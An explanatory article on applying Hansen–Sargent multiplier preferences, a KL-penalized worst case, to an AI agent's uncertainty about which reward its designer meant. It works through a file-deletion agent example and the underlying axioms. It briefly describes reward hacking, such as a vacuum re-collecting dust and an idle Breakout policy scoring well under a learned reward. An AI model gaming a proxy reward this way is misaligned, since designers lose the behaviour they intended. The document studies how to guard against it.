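# Multiplier preferences over reward hypotheses: worst cases penalized by KL divergence

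## Uncertainty about which reward function the designer meant

Multiplier preferences are a rule for ranking options when the decision maver has probabilities but does not fully trust them. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who named the rule, built it around an imaginary adversary who can change the probabilities for the worse but is penalized for every change. The rule can also be applied to uncertainty about an AI system's goal. Such a system usually works towards a goal that someone wrote down or that a program estimated from human judgements, and this goal can differ from what the designer meant. A system that considers several candidate goals, each with a probability, needs a way to choose actions that takes all of them into account.

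### Reward, policy and return

The usual setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts in an environment step by step and collects a numerical reward at each step. The reward function fixes those numbers: it takes the state of the environment, the action and the state that follows, and gives back a score. A policy is the agent's rule of conduct. For every situation it fixes the probability of each available action. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines the return of a policy π as

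J(π) = E[ Σ_t γ^t · r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ]

Here r is the reward function, s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over the randomness in the policy's choices and the environment's responses. For example, a policy that earns 10 half the time and 0 the other half has a return of 5. The return doesn't average over uncertainty about r, because r is fixed in this definition.

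In practice r comes from people. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, use the example of a coding agent that maintains a company's software. Its designer might write the reward by hand, for instance as the number of unit tests passed, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people choose between pairs of outputs and a neural network learns to predict their choices. Either way the agent maximizes a proxy, because the true reward function, which expresses the designer's preferences, is too complex for her to write out exactly. For language models, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) similarly distinguishes the learned reward model from a "ground truth" reward that is hard to specify.

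The gap matters mainly because agents optimize. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) defines reward hacking as an agent discovering an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. A standard example is a vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dust and ejects the dust to collect it again.

### The written reward as evidence

One response is to treat the proxy as an observation about what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of the goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed this approach, which interprets the proxy based on the situations the designer had in mind when she wrote it.

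In their example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot called Rob. She wants Rob to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, and she tests her reward function on maps with only those terrains. Once deployed, Rob encounters lava. Alice never considered lava, so her reward function gives it an arbitrary value or none, and a robot that maximizes the function literally may drive into it.

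To draw the right inference Rob needs a model of how designers write rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is likely to write a given proxy to the extent that the proxy leads to good behaviour, by her true standards, in the training environment:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp( c × expected true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces in training )

The constant c represents how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward, given the proxy. One reward function might give lava a large penalty, and another might give it zero reward. Both produce the same behaviour on maps without lava, so Alice's writing the second is no evidence that she meant it rather than the first, and both remain plausible. A reward function that gave a high reward for grass would become less probable, because Alice's proxy leads Rob around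 the grass.

The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that inferred a distribution over true rewards and then planned cautiously entered a lava cell in a smaller share of runs than robots that took the proxy reward literally, even when the designer had built no lava detector. The task became much harder for every method when the reward relied on a classifier whose only classes were dirt, grass and target, because it labelled some lava cells as target. These experiments used small grid worlds with linear reward functions, so they are weak evidence about larger systems.

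Later work has used other sources of evidence. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also uses the designer's answers to queries. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) takes an ensemble of learned models that score intermediate reasoning steps, treats each model as a reward hypothesis, and estimates each one's reliability from validation data.

### The posterior and a running example

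All of these methods end with a list of reward hypotheses R_1, …, R_n, each a candidate for what the designer meant, and a posterior distribution p over them, where p_i is the probability of R_i given the evidence. Every policy π has one return for each hypothesis, J_i(π), which is the return it would have if R_i were the true reward.

The distribution p can represent the agent's uncertainty or the designer's. Researchers commonly take it to be the agent's. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, take it to be the designer's. In their account, the designer could spell out her preferences with enough time, but until she does, she is unsure which specification would match them. They call this specification uncertainty. The arithmetic below is the same in either case.

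Suppose a company's storage is nearly full. An engineer deploys an agent with a reward for disk space freed, after trying the reward on a test server that held only scratch files. The live servers hold ten years of documents. Three readings of her intention remain open:

- Under hypothesis A she wants the space, and nobody will miss the old files.
- Under B she wants the space, but staff still look up an old document now and then, and it costs them something if the document is gone or slow to open.
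- Under C some of the old files are the only copies of records that the company must show to auditors, and losing them is a disaster.

On the test server, the three hypotheses imply the same behaviour, just as the reward functions with and without a lava penalty did on Alice's maps. The trial therefore could not distinguish between them, and their probabilities (0.70, 0.25 and 0.05) are based on what engineers who write such a reward usually want.

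The agent can choose among three policies. Aggressive deletes every file that nobody has opened for a year. Moderate compresses those files into a slow archive, which frees less space but loses nothing. Cautious clears only temporary files that software can regenerate. The returns are invented for illustration.

| Policy | A (0.70) | B (0.25) | C (0.05) | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
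| Aggressive | 10 | 6 | −20 | 7.5 | −20 |
| Moderate | 7 | 6 | 2 | 6.5 | 2 |
| Cautious | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

### The average

The obvious way to use the posterior is to choose the policy with the highest expected return, Σ p_i J_i(π). Aggressive has the highest of the three policies, 0.70 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 + 0.05 × (−20) = 7.5.

Returns are linear in the reward function, so planning for the average over hypotheses is equivalent to planning for their mean reward function, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. Two posteriors with the same mean therefore lead to the same choice, even if the hypotheses nearly agree under one posterior and conflict under the other.

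In the example, the gain under a likely hypothesis outweighs the loss under a disastrous but unlikely one. Aggressive returns 3 points more than Moderate under A, which adds 2.1 to its average after weighting by 0.70. It returns 22 points less under C, which subtracts 1.1 after weighting by 0.05. The average would favour Moderate only if Aggressive's return under C fell below −40.

If −20 measures the disaster correctly and 0.05 is the right probability, a defender of expected value can argue that Aggressive is the right choice, because the average already gives the loss its proper weight. But both numbers are uncertain. If probability moves from A to C until C is just above 0.09, Moderate has the higher expected value, and it is hard to see what evidence could distinguish 5% from 9% on a question like this.

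Learned posteriors can go wrong in the same direction. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) reports a test in the video game Breakout, where the player bats a ball at a wall of bricks. One policy never released the ball, but its average return over the posterior was high, since a reward function that gives a small reward at every time step can give a long, idle game a high return. At the 5th percentile of the posterior, the policy's return was far lower, below that of a weak policy that scored about 2 points in the real game.

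### The hard worst case

The opposite approach is to choose the policy whose lowest return over all the hypotheses, min_i J_i(π), is highest. Decision theorists call this maximin. In the example it selects Cautious, whose lowest return is 3, against 2 and −20 for the other policies.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew a sample of reward functions from the posterior and looked for the path with the best worst case. They compared two versions, one that fixed the worst reward function for the whole path and one that chose it again at every step. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic, and it kept the robot safe more reliably. They explain that it only needs each type of terrain to be penalized by at least one reward function in the sample, while the other version needs a single function that penalizes them all.

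For a finite list of reward functions, Grand-Clément shows that the problem reduces to a linear program, which makes the computation manageable, and that the best policy may have to randomize. For example, suppose one action earns 1 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, and another action does the reverse. An agent that always takes the same action earns 0 in the worst case, but one that tosses a fair coin at each step earns one half per step on average under either hypothesis. Randomizing does not help in the storage example, because no policy earns more than 3 under C.

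Maximin is attractive because it doesn't require trusting the probabilities. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues along similar lines that some ambiguity should not be averaged away, and that the posterior average may be the wrong objective when the agent's set of models may be wrong.

Maximin can be applied without trusting the probabilities, but it also ignores them. Moderate beats Cautious by 4 points under A and by 3 under B, and loses by 1 point under C. Maximin selects Cautious when C has probability 0.05, and would still select it if that probability were one in a million. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, a 1975 essay that its publisher later put online, Harsanyi (2014) argued that the principle leads to absurd decisions. In one example, a New Yorker must choose between a tedious,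 badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, maximin recommends the bad job, however safe flying becomes.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) describes an experiment with the same structure on CartPole, a control task in which a cart moves along a track. The reward is b times the cart's position, where b is uniformly distributed between −1 and 0.2. The cart earns 0.4 on average and −0.2 at worst when it is one unit left of the centre, and exactly 0 at the centre for every b. Maximin therefore keeps the cart at the centre, although going left would earn more with probability 5/6.

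Similar complaints come up in work on language models. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, observe that taking the minimum over several reward models discards everything else in the distribution. They use this to explain an earlier finding by Eisenstein and colleagues, that the minimum can do worse than the plain mean when the models are few or correlated. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded a related cost in their own method: a robot that avoids unfamiliar things because they might be lava will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. (The minimum also presupposes that 3 points under A and 3 points under C are worth the same, which nothing in the inference guarantees.)

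### KL divergence

Neither rule selects Moderate, which gives up 1 point of average return and in exchange does 22 points better under C. A rule in between could let an adversary replace the posterior p with another distribution q that puts more weight on the bad hypotheses, and charge the adversary for moving away from p. That requires a measure of how far q has moved. The one that multiplier preferences use is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or relative entropy:

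KL(q‖p) = Σ q_i log(q_i / p_i)

The KL divergence of q from p is the average, weighted by q, of the logarithm of the ratio between each hypothesis's probability under q and its probability under p. It is 0 when q equals p and positive otherwise. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the conventions for zero probabilities. A hypothesis with probability 0 under q contributes nothing, and the divergence is infinite if q gives weight to a hypothesis that has probability 0 under p.

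Suppose the adversary triples the probability of C at the expense of A, so that q is (0.60, 0.25, 0.15). With natural logarithms,

KL(q‖p) = 0.60 × log(0.60/0.70) + 0.25 × log(1) + 0.15 × log(3) ≈ −0.092 + 0 + 0.165 ≈ 0.072.

This small shift changes the ranking. Under q, the average for Aggressive drops from 7.5 to 4.5, while the average for Moderate drops only from 6.5 to 6.0. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions (KL(p‖q) is about 0.053), so mathematicians do not count it as a true distance.

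The hard worst case evaluates Aggressive by moving all the weight onto C, without any penalty. That move has a KL divergence of log(1/0.05), or about 3.0. If C had a probability of one in a million, the divergence would be about 13.8. An adversary penalized in proportion to KL divergence therefore incurs a small penalty for exploiting a plausible disaster and a large one for exploiting a far-fetched disaster. This replaces the hard minimum with a soft minimum, which takes the probabilities into account.

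## The penalized worst case and its solution

Charging the adversary for KL divergence requires a price that converts divergence into reward. Write θ for that price, the number of points of reward that the adversary pays for each unit of divergence. The penalized worst case of a policy π is

V_θ(π) = min_q [ Σ q_i J_i(π) + θ · KL(q‖p) ]

The agent commits to π, and the adversary then picks the distribution q that minimizes the bracket. Moving probability towards hypotheses under which π does badly lowers the first term and raises the second, so the adversary stops when a further shift would raise the second term more than it lowers the first. The agent chooses the policy with the highest V_θ. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, interprets θ as the decision maker's degree of trust in the reference probabilities. A higher θ increases the penalty for any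 departure from p, and an infinite θ forces q to equal p.

The returns J_i(π) are already averages over the randomness in the environment, so the adversary can make hypothesis C more likely but cannot change the probabilities of random outcomes within a hypothesis.

### The variational formula

Searching over every possible q would be slow with many hypotheses, but the minimum has a closed form, the soft minimum:

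V_θ(π) = −θ log Z, where Z = Σ p_i exp(−J_i(π)/θ)

The adversary reaches it at the tilted posterior

q*_i = p_i exp(−J_i(π)/θ) / Z

Each hypothesis keeps its posterior probability as a starting weight. The exponential factor then multiplies that weight by more the worse the policy does under the hypothesis, and dividing by Z makes the weights sum to 1. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) credits the result to Donsker and Varadhan, who published it in 1975, and calls q* the Gibbs tilt. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) states it for finite sums under the name "duality formula for variational inference". (Its use for decisions began in control theory, with work that Strzalecki traces back to 1973.)

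Calculus is one way to find q*. Hahami and colleagues set the derivative of the bracket to zero, subject to the probabilities summing to 1. For each hypothesis this gives

J_i + θ (log(q_i/p_i) + 1) = λ

where λ is the same constant for every i. Solving for q_i gives a multiple of p_i exp(−J_i/θ).

A proof by substitution, which *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) and Hashidate (2026), in *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility*, both give in a line or two, needs no calculus and also establishes that no other q does as well. Start by taking the logarithm of the definition of q* and rearranging:

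J_i = −θ log Z − θ log(q*_i/p_i)

Now let q be any distribution the adversary might choose, and average both sides with weights q_i:

Σ q_i J_i = −θ log Z − θ Σ q_i log(q*_i/p_i)

Finally add the penalty, θ Σ q_i log(q_i/p_i). The p_i cancel, which leaves

Σ q_i J_i + θ · KL(q‖p) = −θ log Z + θ · KL(q‖q*)

The left side is the adversary's bracket. On the right, −θ log Z does not depend on q, so the adversary can influence only the last term, θ times the divergence of its choice from q*. That term is never negative. Since log x is at most x − 1,

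−KL(q‖q*) = Σ q_i log(q*_i/q_i) ≤ Σ (q*_i − q_i) ≤ 0

where the sums run over the hypotheses to which q gives weight. Equality holds only when q equals q*. The smallest value of the bracket is therefore −θ log Z, and q* is the only distribution that attains it.

If the adversary leaves p unchanged, so that q = p, the bracket equals the plain average. The leftover term is then θ · KL(p‖q*), which is exactly the amount by which the average exceeds the soft minimum.

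### The storage agent again

Take Aggressive, the policy that deletes every file nobody has opened for a year, and set θ = 10.

| | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return J_i | 10 | 6 | −20 | |
| Posterior p_i | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1 |
| exp(−J_i/10) | 0.368 | 0.549 | 7.389 | |
| p_i × exp(−J_i/10) | 0.258 | 0.137 | 0.369 | 0.764 |
| Tilted posterior q*_i | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 1 |

The soft minimum is −10 × log 0.764, or 2.69. The adversary raises the probability of C, under which the deleted files include the only copies of audit records, from 0.05 to 0.48. Computing the bracket directly gives the same answer up to rounding. Aggressive's average return under q* is −5.22 and the KL divergence of q* from p is 0.79, so the bracket is −5.22 + 10 × 0.79 = 2.68.

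The tilt depends on the policy. Against Moderate, which compresses the files into a slow archive, the same adversary raises the probability of C only to 0.08, because Moderate's return under C is 5 points below its return under A. Against Cautious, it leaves the posterior unchanged, because Cautious returns 3 under every hypothesis and no shift would lower its expected return.

The same calculation for other values of θ gives the soft minimums below. The top row is the plain average, and the bottom row is the lowest return.

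| θ | Aggressive | Moderate | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7.50 | 6.50 | 3.00 |
| 100 | 7.27 | 6.49 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.69 | 6.43 | 3.00 |
| 1 | −17.00 | 4.83 | 3.00 |
| 0.2 | −19.40 | 2.60 | 3.00 |
| Lowest | −20.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

The rule selects Aggressive at θ = 100, as averaging does, and Cautious at θ = 0.2, as maximin does. For every θ from about 0.33 to about 28, it selects Moderate, which neither averaging nor maximin would choose. That range is wide because Moderate gives up little under A and loses little under C. How to choose θ within the range is a separate problem, but in this example the selection doesn't depend on its exact value.

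Unlike maximin, the rule also depends on the probabilities. If C had a probability of one in a million and the rest of its weight went to A, at θ = 10 Aggressive would score 8.84 and Moderate 6.74, so the agent would delete the files.

The tilted posterior also gives the sensitivity of V_θ to each return, since a small improvement under hypothesis i raises V_θ by q*_i times that improvement. If the engineer could raise Aggressive's return under C from −20 to −19, the average would rise by 0.05, while the soft minimum at θ = 10 would rise by about 0.47. An agent that uses the soft minimum to search for a better policy will therefore put much of its effort into the audit records.

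### Between the average and the minimum

The soft minimum always lies between the lowest return and the average return under p. The bracket equals this average when q = p, so its minimum over q cannot be higher. The average return under any q is at least the lowest J_i, and the penalty is never negative, so the bracket cannot fall below the lowest return.

As θ falls to zero, V_θ approaches the hard worst case. Let w be the hypothesis with the lowest return. An adversary that puts all its weight on w pays θ log(1/p_w), so

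J_w ≤ V_θ(π) ≤ J_w + θ log(1/p_w)

and the upper limit closes in on the lower one. For Aggressive at θ = 1 the upper limit is −20 + 3.00 = −17.00, which agrees with the table to two decimals. The gap closes more slowly for an improbable hypothesis, because log(1/p_w) is larger, but it closes for any hypothesis with positive probability. Very low values of θ therefore bring back maximin's indifference to how far-fetched a disaster is.

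As θ grows without limit, V_θ approaches the average return. The penalty at q* is never larger than the most the adversary could lower the expected return, which is the difference between the average and the lowest return. The KL divergence of q* from p is therefore at most that difference divided by θ, so it shrinks to zero and q* approaches p.

V_θ never decreases as θ rises between the two ends. For each fixed q, raising θ cannot lower the bracket, because KL divergence is never negative, so the minimum over q cannot fall either. Chowdhary and Dupuis (2011), in *Distinguishing and integrating aleatoric and epistemic variation in uncertainty quantification*, prove the corresponding result for engineering costs, where the signs are reversed, by differentiating the log-exponential formula. The slope of V_θ is the KL divergence of the adversary's chosen q. For Aggressive at θ = 10 the slope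 is 0.79, so raising θ from 10 to 11 would add somewhat less than 0.8 to the score.

Similarly, if one policy does at least as well as another under every hypothesis, its bracket is at least as high for every q, so its V_θ is at least as high too. An agent using the rule will therefore never prefer a policy that is worse under every hypothesis about what the designer meant.

Researchers in several fields use the same formula under other names. In finance and risk-sensitive reinforcement learning, its negative is called the entropic risk measure. *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) gives the same two limits for that measure. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2014) calls the formula the free energy, a term from physics, and also lets the parameter change sign. When θ is negative, the formula gives values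 above the average, up to the highest return, as if the environment were cooperating with the agent.

### Constants and units

Adding the same constant k to the return under every hypothesis adds k to V_θ. The average rises by k because the q_i sum to 1, and the penalty doesn't depend on the returns. A policy with the same return under every hypothesis therefore scores exactly that return, as Cautious does. In finance, this property gives the measure a practical meaning. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) describes the risk of a position as the smallest sum of money that would make it acceptable to a regulator.

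Adding a bonus of 5 points under every hypothesis, whichever policy the agent follows, changes none of its decisions. Adding the bonus under A alone could change them, because C would then look worse by comparison and the adversary would shift more weight to it.

A value such as θ = 10 is meaningful only relative to a fixed reward scale, so changing the units of reward preserves the agent's preferences only if θ is rescaled too. If every return and θ double, each J_i/θ and the tilted posterior stay the same, and V_θ doubles. If only the returns double, the agent becomes more pessimistic. By Strzalecki's theorem, two versions of the rule describe the same preferences only if they share the reference probabilities and θ is rescaled along with the utilities.

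### Mixing policies as a hedge

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin once, before it starts work, and follows π if it lands heads and π′ if it lands tails. Under each hypothesis its return is halfway between the returns of the two policies. For any q the bracket for this mixture is also halfway between the two separate brackets, because the KL term is the same in both. Each of those brackets is at least as large as its own minimum, so

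V_θ(mixture) ≥ ½ V_θ(π) + ½ V_θ(π′)

The same holds for unequal weights. In mathematical terms, V_θ is a concave function of the returns.

At θ = 28, Aggressive and Moderate are almost tied, with scores of 6.47 and 6.48. A coin toss between them has returns of 8.5, 6 and −9 and scores 6.69, more than either. Strzalecki's axioms include this behaviour as uncertainty aversion, which requires that if a decision maker is indifferent between two options, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

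Mixing gains more when the policies fail under different hypotheses. In the earlier example, each of two actions earns a reward under only one of two hypotheses. If the reward is 10, the hypotheses are equally likely and θ = 5, each action scores 2.83. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss scores 5, because the expected reward is 5 under either hypothesis and the adversary can't lower it by changing their probabilities.

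This gain depends on the adversary being unable to change the coin's probabilities. A lemma in *RASR* (2022) shows that when the entropic risk measure also covers the agent's own randomization, the best randomized choice does no better than the best single action. In the example just given, treating the coin and the hypothesis as one combined gamble produces 10 half the time and 0 half the time, and the score is 2.83 again. Chowdhary and Dupuis average first over quantities whose distribution the analyst knows and apply the exponential formula only to the rest, because protecting against errors in a known distribution loosens the bounds for no benefit. This is a reason to leave the coin out of the exponential formula, since an agent that tosses its own coin surely knows the distribution. An agent that cares about the single outcome, and not only about the average within each hypothesis, would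 have grounds to object to leaving it out.

Concavity also connects the rule to maximizing expected return. If the agent may mix policies freely, the policy with the highest V_θ also has the highest average return under its tilted posterior. Otherwise another policy would have a higher average under that posterior, and mixing in a little of it would raise V_θ. The agent thus acts like an expected-value maximizer with more pessimistic probabilities, but it cannot compute those probabilities in advance because they depend on the policy it chooses.

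### Variance and skew

When θ is large compared with the spread of the returns, a series describes what the penalty does. The logarithm of the average of exp(tJ) expands in powers of t, with coefficients that statisticians call cumulants. The first cumulant is the mean, the second is the variance, and the third is the average cubed deviation from the mean. Setting t = −1/θ and multiplying by −θ gives

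V_θ = mean − variance/(2θ) + third cumulant/(6θ²) − fourth cumulant/(24θ³) + …

These cumulants all describe the distribution of a policy's return across the reward hypotheses, weighted by the posterior. If that distribution is Gaussian, every cumulant after the second is zero, and the soft minimum is exactly the mean minus variance/(2θ).

Variance lowers the score whether the surprises are good or bad. A long tail of bad returns makes the third cumulant negative, which lowers the score further, while a long tail of good returns makes it positive, which offsets part of the variance penalty. *On stochastic control problems with higher-order moments* (2024) notes that some investors also prefer a long right tail.

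For instance, suppose one policy returns 11 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1, and another returns 9 with probability 0.9 and 19 with probability 0.1. Both have a mean of 10 and a variance of 9, so at θ = 5 the first two terms of the series give 9.1 for each. The soft minimum is 8.53 for the first policy, which has a rare low return, and 9.45 for the second, which has a rare high return.

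Aggressive has the first kind of distribution. Its variance is 42.75 and its third cumulant is about −1,030, almost all of it due to C. At θ = 100 the first three terms give 7.5 − 0.214 − 0.017 = 7.269, and the exact value is 7.268. At θ = 10 they give 7.5 − 2.14 − 1.72 = 3.65, but the exact value is 2.69. The skew term, which a method that keeps only the mean and variance would miss, is then nearly as large as the variance term. At θ = 1 the three terms sum to about −185, although no hypothesis gives Aggressive a return below −20. The series is useful for understanding mild pessimism, but an agent with a finite list of hypotheses can compute the closed form.

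### A guarantee for each hypothesis

V_θ is a minimum over every q, so it cannot exceed the bracket for any particular q. Let the adversary put all its weight on hypothesis i. The average return is then J_i(π) and the KL divergence is log(1/p_i), which gives V_θ(π) ≤ J_i(π) + θ log(1/p_i), or

J_i(π) ≥ V_θ(π) − θ log(1/p_i)

The soft minimum of a policy therefore sets a floor under its return for every hypothesis on the list, and the floor is lower for hypotheses with lower posterior probability. For Moderate at θ = 1, where V_θ is 4.83, the floors compare with the true returns as follows.

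| Hypothesis | log(1/p_i) | Floor | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 4.47 | 7 |
| B | 1.39 | 3.44 | 6 |
| C | 3.00 | 1.83 | 2 |

The floor is tightest under C, where it matters most. The distance between the true return and the floor is θ log(1/q*_i), which shrinks as the adversary puts more weight on hypothesis i. At θ = 1, the adversary puts 84% of its weight on C, so the distance there is 0.17.

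Chowdhary and Dupuis use a more general version. Their bound, restated for returns instead of costs, is that the average return of π under any distribution q is at least V_θ(π) − θ · KL(q‖p). This covers an agent that has the right list of hypotheses but somewhat wrong probabilities. If the true weights were (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), which have a divergence of 0.072 from p, Moderate's score at θ = 10 would guarantee an average return of at least 5.71, and the actual average would be 6.0.

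The guarantee weakens quickly as θ rises. At θ = 10, Moderate's floor under C is about −23.5, which is valid but of little use when the actual return is 2. A probability of one in a million lowers a hypothesis's floor by 13.8θ, and a hypothesis with probability zero has no floor.

A safe option makes the guarantee more useful, because it then holds before the agent compares any other policies. Cautious scores 3 at every θ, so the chosen policy must score at least 3, and its return under hypothesis i must be at least 3 − θ log(1/p_i). At θ = 1, this bound is about 0 under C. Maximizing the average gives no such guarantee, since a large enough reward under A can outweigh any loss under C. With the soft minimum at θ = 1, Aggressive's loss of 20 under C keeps its score at or below −17, however much storage it frees under A.

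## Robust control, variational preferences and the axioms behind the penalty

Engineers used the soft minimum before economists did. David Jacobson in 1973 and Peter Whittle in 1981 studied how to control systems with quadratic costs whose state responds linearly to the controls and to random disturbances. Their controllers maximized the soft minimum of the return instead of its average, taking the soft minimum over the disturbances rather than over reward hypotheses. *Risk and Model Uncertainty*, a lecture from QuantEcon's online economics course, calls this the risk-sensitivity operator. A controller that uses it treats its model of the system as correct and is more risk-averse than one that maximizes the average. But *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) reports that Jacobson and Whittle also showed that the same controller solves a game against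 an adversary who disturbs the system and is penalized for doing so.

### A model that is slightly wrong

Hansen and Sargent took up the second reading in economics. Their decision maker has one fully specified model, for instance of how income and prices move, but treats it as an approximation. She fears that the data come from another model that is hard to distinguish from hers with finite data. In 2001 they proposed two ways to limit the adversary who picks that other model. Multiplier preferences penalize its KL divergence from her model, and constraint preferences set a fixed limit on that divergence. The later paper, published as Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2006), relates several such games to each other and to risk-sensitive control.

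The link is easiest to see in continuous time. Suppose the state x drifts at rate μ and random shocks of size σ hit it. The adversary can add a push h to the shocks, which changes the drift by σh, and pays θh²/2 per unit of time. Write V′ for the rate at which the decision maker's future prospects improve as x rises. The adversary then minimizes

(θ/2)h² + σhV′

The best push is h = −σV′/θ, and substituting it leaves −σ²V′²/(2θ). Since σ²V′² is the variance of the decision maker's prospects per unit of time, the game subtracts variance/(2θ) at every moment, which is exactly the term a risk-sensitive controller subtracts.

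### Doubt about the reward

The formula stays the same for reward hypotheses, but watching the environment does not resolve doubts about reward. A decision maker who doubts a model of the economy can watch the economy, and with enough data her doubts would fade. Hansen and colleagues had to prevent this, so they discount future KL divergence, which lets the adversary use alternatives that an infinite record would rule out but a finite one might not. An agent that is unsure of its reward does not need this discounting. When the storage agent deletes a file, the servers look the same whether the engineer doesn't mind the loss or needs the file for an audit, so the agent can distinguish these hypotheses only with evidence about the engineer.

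The adversary is also more limited than in robust control, where it can generate alternatives by perturbing a single reference model. Here it can only reweight the listed reward hypotheses, so if the list omits what the engineer actually wants, no value of θ will add it. The adversary also chooses only once. In a control problem it can perturb the state at each moment, but the true reward function does not change while the agent works, so a single q applies to the whole policy.

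An agent could doubt both its model of the environment and its posterior over rewards. Hashidate analyses a criterion that would fit this case, with one penalty coefficient for departures from each model and another for departures from the weights on the models. The two penalties merge into a single KL penalty on the joint distribution only if the coefficients are equal. The penalized worst case V_θ is the case in which the first coefficient is infinite, since its adversary does not alter the environment model.

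### Variational preferences

KL divergence is only one possible charge. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, characterize all the rankings of the form

V(π) = min_q [ Σ q_i J_i(π) + c(q) ]

where c(q) is what the adversary pays for q. The cost must be convex, satisfy a mild continuity condition and be zero for at least one distribution. In their reading, the utilities capture the decision maker's attitude to risk, and c captures her attitude to not knowing the probabilities.

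Their framework has states of the world, only one of which is true, and acts, which assign a lottery over prizes to each state. Here a state is a reward hypothesis, an act is a policy, and the lottery is the randomness that remains once the hypothesis is given. The prizes have to be amounts of return, because an outcome such as a deleted file has no single value across the hypotheses. (Like maximin, this presumes that a point is worth the same under each of them.)

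A ranking has the variational form if and only if it satisfies six axioms. Five are substantive, and the other requires only that the decision maker prefer some option to another.

**Weak order.** The agent can compare any two policies, and its comparisons are transitive. Transitivity is hard to fault, but completeness demands a lot. *The Structure of Variational Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) identifies the comparisons the decision maker is sure of, which are those that still hold when both options are mixed with any third one. Under the KL penalty, if returns have no upper or lower limit, the agent is sure only when one policy does at least as well as the other under every hypothesis, so it is never sure how Aggressive compares with Moderate. An agent that could stop and ask the engineer might reasonably decline to rank them, but one that has to act on its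 own can't.

**Monotonicity** requires that if one policy is at least as good as a second under every hypothesis, the agent ranks the first at least as high as the second. The soft minimum satisfies this axiom, and uncertainty about the reward is no reason to drop the axiom.

**Continuity** means that small changes in the mixing probabilities do not make the ranking jump, so no loss can be treated as infinitely bad. A variational ranking therefore cannot express an absolute rule that the agent never destroys audit records, whatever the gain and however small the chance. A designer who wants such a rule would have to impose it as a separate restriction on the policies.

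**Uncertainty aversion** requires a mixture of two equally good policies to be at least as good as either one, as in the coin toss between Aggressive and Moderate. The axiom does not require pessimism, since an agent that maximizes the average return is indifferent to the mixture and so satisfies it too. It excludes agents that like gambling on what the designer meant, which a designer has little reason to build.

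The sixth axiom, weak certainty independence, needs more space.

### Adding the same amount to everything

Suppose a biased coin decides whether the agent's chosen policy runs or is replaced by a substitute that, like Cautious, has the same return under every hypothesis. Weak certainty independence requires that, for a given coin, the ranking of policies does not depend on how good the substitute is. In terms of returns, this means that adding the same constant to every policy's return under every hypothesis does not change the ranking, a property the soft minimum already has.

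Two other axioms are stronger than this one. Full independence allows any substitute, including one whose return varies with the hypothesis, and together with the order, monotonicity and continuity axioms it implies the plain average. Certainty independence, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler introduced in 1989, still requires a constant substitute but also requires that the ranking not depend on the coin's bias. Andrews, Li and Shang (2026) illustrate it in *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* with a statistician whose choice between two estimators should not change if, with some probability, she will have to use a third estimator whose expected loss is the same in every case.

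The multiplier rule satisfies the weak axiom but violates Gilboa and Schmeidler's. At θ = 10, the storage agent prefers Moderate to Aggressive, with scores of 6.43 and 2.69. If Cautious replaces the chosen policy with probability 0.9, the scores become 3.35 for Moderate and 3.43 for Aggressive. The agent now prefers Aggressive, which violates Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom. If Cautious returned 5 instead of 3, both scores would rise by 1.8 and the order would stay the same, as the weak axiom requires.

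This reversal is awkward because the toss gives no information about what the engineer meant. Before the toss, the agent plans to delete the files if its own policy runs, but once the coin has landed that way, it prefers to compress them. The preference changes because dilution shrinks the differences in return while θ stays fixed, so the adversary gains less from each unit of divergence. A defender can reply that small stakes deserve less caution, but deleting the records would do the same harm with or without the toss.

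Another objection is that the weak axiom demands too much. Xue (2019) weakens it so that a decision maker can become more tolerant of uncertainty as she grows wealthier. For example, a company with a large surplus might accept a gamble on what the engineer meant that would ruin a smaller company. The case for the axiom seems stronger for an AI system than for a person, at least when a program has learned the reward from comparisons between outputs. Such comparisons reveal differences in reward but leave the zero point arbitrary, and an agent's caution should not depend on an arbitrary number. Xue's objection is stronger where zero has a meaning, such as bankruptcy.

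### The sure-thing principle

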